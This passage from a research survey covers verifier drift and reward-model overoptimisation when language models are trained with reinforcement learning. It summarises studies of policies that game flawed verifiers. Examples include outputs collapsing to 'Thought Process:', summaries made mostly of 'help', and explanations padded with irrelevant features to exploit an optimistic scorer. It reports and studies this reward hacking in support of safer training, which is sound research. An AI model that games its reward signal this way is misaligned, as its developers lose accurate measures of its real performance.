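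An improving policy solves more hard questions, so this pattern can raise the verifier's overall false negative rate. Suppose half the questions are easy, half are hard, and the verifier's false negative rates on them are 0.6% and 49%. If the policy solves 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones, the overall rate is 5.4%. If training raises those figures to 98% and 60%, the overall rate rises to 19%. This counts as drift, although the verifier's error rate on each kind of question hasn't changed. The filtered comparison deliberately removes this effect, so it doesn't predict the error rate a developer would see during training.

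### How long a fine-tuned judge stays accurate

Many judges are trained on labelled answers from particular models, and stronger models soon follow. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to such judges when the stronger models arrive. It divided nine generators into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one. On DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, the older models solved 17–26% of problems per attempt and the newer ones 42–50%. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 fields, the ranges were 35–43% and 56–69%.

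Each judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer from the same generator. It scored a point only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The researchers fine-tuned three backbones, or starting models: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. They left Llama out of the MMLU-Pro experiments. Of the three training recipes, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the judge to imitate correct judgments written by GPT-4o, direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes correct judgments more likely relative to incorrect ones, and the third combines the two.

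The table shows the range of accuracy changes, in percentage points, across backbones and recipes. An "old" judge was trained on the older models' answers, and a "new" judge on the newer models' answers.

| Comparison | DeepScaleR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge, on newer rather than older answers | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| New judge rather than old, on newer answers | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
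| New judge rather than old, on older answers | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| Either judge, on unseen rather than seen questions | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.5 to −1.2 |

Every old judge was less accurate on newer answers, but the first row alone doesn't show that its training data had gone stale, because the backbones were also less accurate on newer answers before any fine-tuning. On DeepScaleR, the backbones lost 3.5 points on average and the old judges lost 3.6. Better evidence of stale training data is that eight of the nine new judges were more accurate on newer answers than on older ones. This suggests that newer answers are not inherently harder to judge and that a judge can learn to handle them. On DeepScaleR, training on newer answers instead of older ones raised accuracy on newer answers by an average of 4.1 points and lowered it on older ones by 1.1. The gain on newer answers was at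 most 2.0 points with SFT alone and at least 4.0 with the recipes that included DPO.

The MMLU-Pro drops are too small to interpret individually. Each test set had 2,500 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point. All six accuracies fell, but the judges shared test questions, so the drops aren't six independent pieces of evidence.

The researchers also tried updating the old DeepScaleR judges with further DPO training on newer answers. This raised accuracy on newer answers by 3.3 points for Llama, 0.7 for Mistral and zero for Ministral. In the full accuracy figures, judges trained from scratch were still about 4 points ahead of the updated judges for every backbone, which contradicts Singh and colleagues' conclusion that retraining from scratch then offers little further benefit for Ministral and Mistral. The comparison was uneven, since the updated judges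 made one pass through the newer answers and the judges trained from scratch made three. With a setting that let the judges move further from their starting point, Ministral and Mistral were less accurate on newer answers after the update than before it.

Unfamiliar questions often reduce a judge's accuracy more than unfamiliar generators do. On DeepScaleR, accuracy on new answers averaged 4.9 points lower for questions the judge had never seen than for questions from its training data. The untuned backbones' accuracy differed by less than 2 points between the two sets, so the unseen questions were not much harder in themselves. A judge fine-tuned on a run's training prompts may therefore be less accurate on new prompts than its accuracy on the training prompts suggests.

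These effects are much smaller than the 51-point drop in the true negative rate, probably in part because the tasks differ. A judge that must choose between two answers can't accept both, so a growing tendency to accept plausible work lowers its accuracy less. For the same reason, pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how often a pass/fail verifier would reward wrong answers.

### A verifier that helped on one task and failed on another

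*When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) changed the task rather than the generator. Unlike the other two studies, it also trained a model on the verifier's scores. This model, which reads images and text, wrote four answers to each question. A frozen Gemini model scored the answers without an answer key, and DPO then made the highest-scoring answer more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one.

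With Qwen3-VL-4B as the learner and Gemini-3.1-Pro as the verifier, accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images, rose from 65.4% to 75.0% on the training questions and from 65.0% to 73.0% on held-out questions. On MMMU, which covers many academic subjects, the same pair gained 3.8 points on the training questions and lost 0.8 on held-out ones. Across six pairs of learners and verifiers, the average change on MMMU was +3.52 points on the training questions and −1.42 on held-out ones. Lin calls this silent negative transfer because a developer who checked only the training questions would see an improvement.

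Verifier error explains only part of the result. When Lin used correct answers to decide which responses to prefer, accuracy rose by 6.67 points on the training questions but only 0.80 on the held-out ones. The verifier's mistakes lowered held-out accuracy by about 2.2 points compared with using correct answers. All six pairs shared the same 200 held-out questions, and with so few, each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 3.5 points. The evidence that the gains failed to transfer is therefore stronger than the evidence that training did harm.

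Lin also compared the directions in which different preferences would move the learner's parameters. Let $g_V$ be the update from the verifier's preferences, $g_P^*$ the update from correct preferences on the training questions, and $g_Q^*$ the update from correct preferences on held-out questions. The cosine between two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Write $F$ for the cosine between $g_V$ and $g_P^*$, and $T$ for the cosine between $g_P^*$ and $g_Q^*$. The angle between $g_V$ and $g_Q^*$ cannot exceed the sum of the angles that $F$ and $T$ describe, so its cosine is at least

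$$\cos\big(\arccos F+\arccos T\big).$$

$F$ measures how closely the verifier's update matches the correct one, and $T$ measures how well the correct update transfers to held-out questions. For Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, before any training, $F$ was 0.76 on MathVista but only 0.29 on MMMU. On MathVista, $T$ was 0.78, so the bound guarantees a cosine of at least 0.19 between the verifier's update and the held-out update. The measured cosine was 0.61. For a different pair on MMMU, $F=0.38$ and $T=0.31$ give a bound of −0.76, which doesn't guarantee a positive cosine. The measured cosine was −0.13, so the verifier's update pointed slightly away from the held-out update.

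Lin discarded unreliable preferences, keeping only those in which the verifier gave the preferred answer a score of at least 0.9. This raised the average held-out change on MMMU from −1.42 to +0.98, with an improvement for all six pairs.

This shows that a successful run on one task is poor evidence that the same verifier will work on another. It is not verifier drift as defined here, because the prompts changed and the verifier was already less faithful on MMMU before training began.

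### Stronger models as stand-ins for later checkpoints

Cross-model tests take little compute because researchers can generate the answers once and reuse them for any number of verifiers. They can also run the tests before training starts. If every model answers the same questions, they know that any change in a verifier's error rate comes from the answers.

Singh and colleagues used the same questions for the weaker and stronger generators, which matters because the eligible questions depend on the generator. A question was eligible only if the generator answered it both correctly and incorrectly at least once in 20 attempts. On MMLU-Pro, 76% of questions met this condition for Llama-3.1-8B but only 34% for Llama-3.3-70B, which answered many easy questions correctly every time. If the researchers had kept all the eligible questions for each group, the stronger models' answers would have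 come from harder questions, and the judges' extra mistakes could have looked like an effect of stronger generators.

Matching cannot make a stronger model equivalent to a policy trained on the verifier's scores. By the tilt formula, such training makes outputs that the verifier overrates more common, whereas a stronger model trained for other purposes has no particular tendency to produce them. Gupta and Joshi cite a training run in which 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. A capable model would hardly ever answer a mathematics question that way, so a cross-model test would miss the loophole. Gupta and Joshi suspect that tests on fixed outputs understate how often policies produce exploitable false positives, but they found no study that had measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

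The test can also overstate drift. Moving from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-32B changes the developer, size, training data and writing style at once. A policy held close to its starting point by a KL penalty may never change that much, and its mistakes may stay as easy to catch as they were at the start.

The results also do not automatically extend to answer checkers, which compare only the final answer with a key. The verifiers in all three studies worked without a reference answer, so they could accept a coherent but mistaken argument. An answer checker's errors come instead from formatting, faulty comparison rules and wrong keys, and a stronger model may trigger these errors more or less often than a weaker one.

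## Training runs scored by a stronger reward model

Testing a verifier on other models' outputs doesn't show whether it stays valid when a policy is trained against it. To find out, researchers have to train a policy on the verifier's scores and grade the results by a better standard. For a reward model, the natural standard is human judgment, but grading many training runs this way takes a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in place of human judges. Their models, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, are long out of date, but researchers still use the design.

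### A large reward model in the human's place

The large model, which they called the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters. The basic experiment had four steps.

1. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions.
2. The gold model scored both responses in each pair and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers kept 10,000 for testing.
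3. A smaller reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict these preferences.
4. The researchers optimised the policy against the smaller model's scores. The gold model graded the outputs along the way, but its grades had no effect on the optimisation.

The smaller model is the verifier, the gold model is the reference grader, and the gold score counts as the true reward by definition.

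Gao and colleagues optimised against the verifier in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an update rule older than GRPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ responses and the verifier picks the one it scores highest. This changes the distribution of outputs without changing the policy's parameters. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the initial policy is $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, or 5.9 nats for $n=1{,}000$.

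One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A verifier with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 responses and a description of a tornado from 100. The verifier's score for its pick rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

### How true reward rises and falls

Individual questions are noisy, but averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and shift the scores so that the initial policy averages 0. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward is close to

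$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the verifier and the method of optimisation. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the optimisation pressure in the theory above.) A larger $\alpha$ makes the true reward rise faster as the policy moves, and a larger $\beta$ makes the rise slow and reverse sooner. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

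Gao and colleagues link $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to two kinds of verifier error. Random noise in the scores causes some outputs to be selected by luck, which lowers $\alpha$ relative to the growth of the verifier's score. Under simple assumptions about the noise, though, the true reward would still rise whenever the verifier's score did. They attribute the eventual fall in true reward, and hence most of $\beta$, to the verifier scoring outputs unlike those it was trained on.

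The true reward peaks where its derivative is zero, which is at $d=\alpha_{\text{bon}}/2\beta_{\text{bon}}$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The table uses invented coefficients, $\alpha_{\text{RL}}=0.33$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}=0.1$. Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted the verifier reward well, but this reward grew roughly in proportion to $d$ at high KL, so the table sets it to $0.33d$.

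| KL divergence, in nats | $d$ | Verifier reward | True reward | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 5 | 1.65 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.30 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| 225 | 15 | 4.95 | 0.89 | 4.06 |
| 400 | 20 | 6.60 | 0.61 | 5.99 |
| 900 | 30 | 9.90 | −0.30 | 10.20 |

The true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 100 and returns to its starting value at about 735. Neither change is visible in the verifier reward. The reward gap grows well before the peak, while the policy is still improving.

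Larger verifiers did better. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every verifier size, while $\beta$ fell steadily as the verifier grew. Because $\beta$ appears inside an exponential, small changes in it have large effects. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.09 in the example moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 100 to about 207 and raises the maximum true reward from 1.00 to 1.30. So a slight error in estimating $\beta$ will make a prediction of the peak from early training far off.

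More training data also helped the verifier, but only if the data were new. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, verifiers of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the results, but training on the same 2,000 four times did not.

In a demanding test of the best-of-$n$ law, Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and successfully predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the coefficients to the early part of each curve and extrapolated, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula.

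Gao and colleagues also compared the usual policy with one of 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and its reward gap was almost the same. So the larger policy didn't exploit the verifier faster, though a comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence. They also warn that the laws may not hold for policies capable of deliberately manipulating a verifier.

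### Distance without direction

The laws describe how far a policy has moved, which is not enough to predict how its outputs changed. Suppose a policy learns to open every output with a greeting that the base policy used once in 100 outputs, but otherwise stays the same. Its KL divergence from the base policy is $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. If it instead learns to always give an overrated answer that the base policy gave just as rarely, its KL divergence is also 4.6 nats. The greeting may be harmless, but the overrated answer makes every output wrong.

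Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement or the same damage, so a KL limit that works for one method can't be assumed to work for another. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against verifier reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### Later work on the laws

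Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, asked whether the same curve appears when there is no separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, such as DPO, train the policy $\pi$ on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses. Write $\lambda$ for the weight of the KL penalty. Training raises the implicit reward

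$$\lambda\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Solving the tilt formula for the score gives this expression, up to a constant for each prompt, so the policy doubles as its own reward model.

Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained to summarise Reddit posts, using three direct alignment methods and seven penalty weights. The reference grader, GPT-4, compared each summary with the one in the dataset. Win rates again rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, the best checkpoint often came a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

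Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well. The results therefore support a curve with a peak but provide little evidence about its exact shape.

The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model held up better. This is compatible with the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters, because in direct alignment a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

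The implicit reward changes with every update, so this is not verifier drift in the strict sense. The cause also differs. The training loss compares only responses in the dataset, so training can make both responses in a pair less likely and shift probability to unlabelled responses. Rafailov and colleagues observed this in a small artificial task. They also found that, among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had almost no relation to the win rate.

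The original laws also do not specify how far a developer can safely train with a given amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses this question by modeling both the true reward at a given KL divergence and the point where it peaks as functions of the number of preference comparisons.

### Measuring the verifier every 50 steps

A falling true reward suggests that the verifier has become less accurate, but doesn't measure its accuracy. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) measured it directly in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Every 50 steps, they took pairs of outputs from the current policy and checked how often the verifier and the reference grader agreed on which was better.

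These training runs used the same four-step design, with a verifier the same size as the policy. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and following general instructions from the AlpacaFarm benchmark. The reference grader was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. Standard training used Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

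With Pythia 1B on summarisation, the verifier's accuracy fell toward chance (50%) as the KL divergence grew. With the paper's own method, sign-certified weighting, it stayed near 60%. Under standard training, the true reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then collapsed, while the verifier reward kept rising. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a divergence of 100 is roughly 2 nats per token. The same divergence would mean a much smaller change per token for a policy that writes thousands of tokens.

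Ono and colleagues also tracked the sign of each output's advantage. Under standard training, the share of outputs with the wrong sign grew during the run. For those outputs, the update went in the opposite direction from the one the reference grader's scores would have produced.

Some of the fall in accuracy may come from training making the policy's outputs more alike, since two outputs of nearly equal quality are hard to rank even for a verifier whose scoring errors haven't grown. The lower accuracy still affects training, because the policy learns from comparisons within each group. But a fall from 60% to 50% doesn't directly measure how much worse the individual scores became.

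The table gives the share of outputs that the reference grader preferred to a reference response, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Task and policy | Base policy | Standard training | Sign-certified weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 ± 0.2% | 21.0 ± 5.4% | 60.0 ± 2.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 ± 0.3% | 66.9 ± 3.1% | 66.0 ± 1.9% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 ± 0.4% | 63.6 ± 6.5% | 72.0 ± 4.2% |
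| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 ± 0.4% | 89.9 ± 2.3% | 91.2 ± 0.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 ± 0.7% | 26.9 ± 5.1% | 48.6 ± 2.1% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 ± 0.6% | 42.3 ± 4.0% | 50.8 ± 3.4% |

Standard training made the policy worse on AlpacaFarm but left it better than the base policy in all four summarisation settings, by a wide margin in three. The Qwen2.5 1.5B verifier averaged 65.8% accuracy over its summarisation run, compared with 52.9% for the Pythia 1B verifier, although both had learned from one comparison per prompt. In a single run with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy, standard training raised the win rate from 46.4% to 87.3%, even though the verifier had only 1 billion parameters. The collapse with Pythia 1B was the worst of the summarisation results and isn't representative of them all.

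### How much depends on the reference grader

Ono and colleagues also had two other models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Gemma-3-27B, grade the same Pythia 1B summaries. Sign-certified weighting had a win rate of 60.0% with Skywork as the grader, 78.5% with GPT-4.1 Nano and 43.7% with Gemma-3-27B, compared with 21.0%, 28.6% and 13.3% for standard training. All three graders put the methods in the same order, so the ranking is fairly secure. The size of the improvement is less certain because it ranged from 30.4 to 49.9 percentage points depending on the grader.

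Skywork had also labelled the verifier's training data, and the researchers chose each method's settings by the reference grader's win rate on the evaluation prompts. The grader's scores were never part of the reward, but they influenced which runs appeared in the table. Gemma had no such role, so its ranking is the most useful check.

A deeper limitation is that these studies measure how far a policy departs from one gold model's preferences, so they miss any error that the verifier shares with that model. For the riddle, the verifier picked a definition of a pothole from 30,000 responses. The gold model gave that definition 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so the experiment counts the pothole as an improvement, though most people would call the sponge the better answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models may keep their results from carrying over to human labels.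 None of the policies in these three studies had more than 7 billion parameters, so their KL thresholds are also a poor guide to today's largest models.

### Limiting the policy's movement

If a verifier is accurate only near the base policy, one response is to keep the policy close with a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty worked like early stopping. The policy settled at a lower KL divergence, but at any given divergence its true reward was the same as without the penalty. Its verifier reward was higher, so the gap between the two was larger. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

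The results depend heavily on the penalty's weight. At a weight of 0.001, Pythia 1B's true reward collapsed under both standard training and sign-certified weighting. At 0.005 and 0.01, sign-certified weighting produced a better policy than standard training. Much heavier penalties in standard training kept the policy near its starting point, so it missed some of the possible improvement. Even a well-chosen weight limits only how far the policy moves, and in theory a policy can exploit heavy-tailed errors without moving far.

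Early stopping keeps the best checkpoint and discards later ones. With Pythia 1B, standard training peaked at a win rate of 55.8 ± 2.0%, then fell to 21.0%. Sign-certified weighting peaked at 62.1 ± 0.7% and finished at 60.0%. Stopping standard training at its peak would therefore have closed about nine-tenths of the 39-point gap between the two final policies.

It is hard to know when to stop training without grading new outputs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests the KL divergence and the disagreement among several reward models as warning signs that are easier to measure.

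### Ensembles

The reward itself can also penalise disagreement among reward models. In uncertainty-weighted optimisation, several reward models trained from different random seeds score each output, and the reward is their average score minus a penalty proportional to the standard deviation. An output that only one model overrates then earns less. Coste and colleagues, cited by Ono and colleagues, found in earlier work that this reduced overoptimisation.

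Training Pythia 1B against an ensemble of three verifiers, each with 410 million parameters, gave a final win rate of 6.1 ± 3.6%, well below the base policy's 15.7%. Three verifiers of 1 billion parameters did no better, at 5.9%. One of the resulting summaries consisted largely of the word "help". With Qwen2.5 1.5B, the ensemble reached 59.6 ± 5.3% on summarisation, somewhat less than standard training with a single verifier.

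An ensemble protects only against errors on which its members differ. Verifiers trained on the same comparisons can all learn the same false pattern, such as a preference for a certain phrase. Their scores then agree, so the penalty for disagreement is small and the policy can exploit the pattern as easily as it could without the ensemble. Disagreement is also limited as a warning sign because it doesn't reveal errors the verifiers share.

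### Reweighting old comparisons

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* takes a different approach and retrains the verifier on the comparisons it already has. This changes the verifier, so it is a form of refresh, but it needs no new outputs or labels. Each old pair of responses $y_1,y_2$ gets the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi_t(y_1)\,\pi_t(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_1)\,\pi_0(y_2)}.$$

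If the current policy is three times as likely as the base policy to write each response in a pair, the pair counts nine times as much as it did without weighting. The weights make the old data represent the current policy's outputs. This helps when the verifier is too simple to match human preferences on every output and has to trade accuracy on some for accuracy on others. Without the weights, even unlimited base-policy data would fit such a verifier to the base policy's outputs rather than the current policy's.

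Retraining the verifier after every policy update would take too many resources, so the method retrains it at intervals. In Ono and colleagues' test with Pythia 1B, retraining the verifier after every 100,000 samples raised the win rate of standard training from 21.0% to 57.6%. With sign-certified weighting, the win rate was 60.0% without retraining and 62.3% with it, though both of these results come from single runs.

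Reweighting becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the base policy. The error bound in the original paper grows in proportion to the largest weight, which can be enormous. At a KL divergence of 100, the logarithm of $\pi_t(y)/\pi_0(y)$ averages 100 over the trained policy's outputs. A dataset from the base policy will hardly ever contain such outputs, so a handful of unusual pairs can dominate the retraining. Raising the weights to a power below 1 evens them out but makes the correction less faithful. Reweighting also can't reveal a loophole if the old data contain no examples of it.

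### Discounting uncertain advantages

Sign-certified weighting leaves the verifier unchanged and alters how much the policy learns from each output. A typical reward model turns an output into a list of numbers, the feature vector $h_j$, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Let $\bar h$ be the average feature vector of the group and $A_j$ the output's advantage. The smallest change to the final layer's weights that can reverse the sign of the advantage has size

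$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}.$$

The method multiplies the advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ sets the amount of caution. For example, with $\epsilon=0.1$, an output with an advantage of 0.5 keeps 60% of it if the output's features lie at distance 2 from the group's average, because $\Delta_j$ is then 0.25. At distance 10, $\Delta_j$ is 0.05 and the multiplier is −1, so training makes the output less likely instead of more likely. The researchers set $\epsilon$ so that a fixed share of each batch gets a negative multiplier. This share was 40% for the Pythia 1B result in the table.

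Ono and colleagues argue that their weighting controls the direction in which the policy moves, while a KL penalty controls how far it moves. However, much of the benefit comes from discounting outputs that score close to the group's average. A version that did only this and ignored the features reached 54.3 ± 2.5%. A small $\Delta_j$ shows only that the verifier's judgment is fragile. The verifier agreed with the reference grader more often on outputs with a large $\Delta_j$, but it can still be wrong about such outputs, and the method then does almost nothing to correct the error.

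Keeping the verifier accurate didn't guarantee a better policy. When only 10% of each batch got a negative multiplier, the Pythia 1B verifier's average accuracy rose from 52.9% to 60.6%, but the final win rate was 20.3%, about the same as with standard training. On summarisation with Qwen2.5 1.5B, raising the share to 50% increased average accuracy from 65.8% to 71.7% but lowered the win rate from 66.9% to 53.6%. The method helped most when preference data were scarce. The researchers report that the Pythia 1B verifier overfitted when there were 20 times as many comparisons. In that setting, a single run of standard training reached a 64.1% win rate, and all six weighting settings scored lower, between 43.0% and 56.1%.

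## Training runs in which the right answer is known for every output

In the reward-model experiments, the reference grader was a model, so any error it shared with the verifier went unnoticed. Some tasks avoid this problem because a program can compute the true reward of every output. Researchers train a policy on a flawed verifier and score the same outputs with the program, but leave the program's scores out of the update. The program takes little compute to run, so they can record both scores at every step and see when the reward gap starts to grow.

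Few tasks let researchers know the right answer for every output, and most of those are simple, such as arithmetic, logic puzzles and rules about access to a computer system. Mathematics problems with an answer key come close, but comparing an output with the key can still produce errors, so researchers sometimes use a strong model to make the comparison.

### An access-control task with an exact score

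Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built their task from gates, which are ordered lists of rules that determine whether a computer system allows or blocks a request. The first rule that matches the request determines the decision. Each request has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and there are 124,416 possible requests. The policy has to state the decision and cite the features that explain it.

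With so few possible requests, a program can work out which explanations are correct. A set of features is sufficient if their values settle the decision whatever the other features are. It is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. Let $E$ be the set of cited features, $M_1, M_2,\dots$ the minimal sufficient reasons for the decision, and $R$ all the features that appear in at least one of them. The true reward combines precision $P$ and recall $Q$:

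$$P=\frac{|E\cap R|}{|E|},\qquad Q=\max_j\frac{|E\cap M_j|}{|M_j|},\qquad r^*=\frac{2PQ}{P+Q},$$

minus penalties for a wrong decision or an overlong answer. Suppose a decision has one minimal reason, made up of three features. Citing exactly those three earns 1, and citing only two of them earns 0.8. Citing all three along with five irrelevant ones earns 0.55, because precision drops to 3/8. A fixed program extracts the cited features from the text, so the score is exact only if that program reads the text correctly.

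### Selection error

The researchers made seven flawed verifiers, each by spoiling one part of this calculation. They then measured how badly each one ranked explanations. For 60 requests, they generated explanations with known citations, some faithful, some incomplete and some padded with irrelevant features. Selection error is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations $y$ and $y'$ with different true rewards, counting a tie as half:

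$$s = P\big(V(y)>V(y') \mid r^*(y)<r^*(y')\big)+\tfrac12\,P\big(V(y)=V(y') \mid r^*(y)<r^*(y')\big).$$

A perfect ranking gives 0 and random guessing gives 0.5. The measurement doesn't require a policy, so a developer can make it before training. Arunkumar and colleagues also recorded whether each verifier was what they call optimistic (scoring explanations too high on average) or pessimistic (scoring them too low).

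They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each verifier, using GRPO-style advantages. Its true reward started at 0.731 on 96 requests to gates it never saw in training. The table shows its final true reward on those requests and the number of steps in which the outputs within each group all received equal scores, so the model learned nothing. Two figures in a cell come from two random seeds.

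| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | Final true reward | Steps without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | Checks whether the cited features settle the decision, so extra ones cost nothing | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall-only | Ignores precision | 0.132 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome-only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 | 137 |
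| 5% noise | Misreads each feature as cited or uncited with this probability | 0.043 | 0.821 | 0 |
| 15% noise | The same | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| 30% noise | The same | 0.308 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Model judge | Uses a language model to extract the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 | 26 |

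The judge's selection error comes from a later measurement on the training gates.

### Padding, starvation, dilution and no harm

The sufficiency verifier drifted as the theory predicts. At the end of the first run, it gave the policy's explanations an average score of 0.940, while their true reward had fallen to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary features. It cited an average of 6.0 features early in training and 7.5 at the end, and in the second run the average rose from 5.1 to 8.6. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Monitoring length would not have revealed the padding, because the explanations used fewer words as training went on. The recall-only verifier, which is also optimistic, led to the same behavior and ended with a score of 0.974 against a true reward of 0.692.

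Training against the outcome-only verifier failed for a different reason. The policy nearly always stated the right decision, so nearly every output got full marks and 137 of the 150 steps gave it no learning signal. The final true reward of 0.714 is within sampling error of the starting value. The verifier was uninformative throughout, but it hardly drifted. Its reward gap was about 0.27 at the start and 0.29 at the end.

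Noise in the verifier weakened the training signal. When the verifier had a 5% chance of misreading each feature, the policy did almost as well as with the exact score, but at 15% and 30% it ended below its starting point. That is worse than the theory of random errors predicts. With ten features, a 15% error rate on each affects 80% of explanations, and how much the score changes depends on what the explanation cites, so the error isn't independent of the output. The verifier's score fell below the true reward, so a developer would at least have seen that something was wrong. The optimiser also affected the outcome. An earlier run at 15% without gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, collapsed to 0.083.

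The remaining verifiers did little or no harm. During training, the verifier with outdated rules came to score explanations 0.31 and 0.38 too low in its two runs, yet both policies were about as good as those trained on the exact score. An error that shifts all scores equally cancels out when GRPO compares outputs within a group, and this verifier still ranked explanations well. The model judge was a useful test because the researchers informally expected the policy to hack it. At step 0, it gave explanations 0.884 on average when their true reward was 0.731. However, its selection error was low, and the policy ended at 0.865. The researchers trained against this judge only once.

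### Predicting the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the results with one formula. Let damage be the final true reward under the exact score minus the final true reward under the flawed verifier, and let $u$ be the fraction of steps that gave the policy a signal. Then

$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u,$$

with $\beta=1.81$ for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. Ranking mistakes thus did 2.3 times as much damage when the verifier erred on the generous side. The likely reason is that a generous mistake rewards some bad behavior the policy can learn, while a harsh one mostly wastes signal. The formula fails for the outcome-only verifier. With $s\approx0.5$ and $u=13/150$ it predicts damage of 0.08, about half of the actual 0.157. The researchers also fitted it after these runs had finished, so the good fit is not evidence that it predicts anything.

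For a better test, they rewrote the training code in another framework and repeated the experiment in eight further configurations, with two different models. The direction of the effect replicated. All ten new runs with the sufficiency verifier did damage, seven by more than two standard errors, and all ten led to more citations. The verifiers with outdated rules and coarse categories again did no measurable harm. Optimistic mistakes were again more harmful, by a factor of 3.2, although the interval of 1.0 to 10.5 is too wide to confirm the size of the difference.

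The size of the damage did not replicate, at 0.218 in the original runs and between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. The researchers tested several explanations, including the number of trained weights, numerical precision and the amount of training, and none accounted for the difference. Developers can therefore use selection error to identify a risky verifier, but they can't yet use it to predict how large the damage will be.

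A hacked policy can score well even when the score is exact. When the researchers tested their models on real access rules, the padding model had the highest average true reward, 0.779, even though its precision was tied for the lowest. Its reward was high because the formula happened to give longer lists of features higher scores on those rules.

### Errors planted in arithmetic problems

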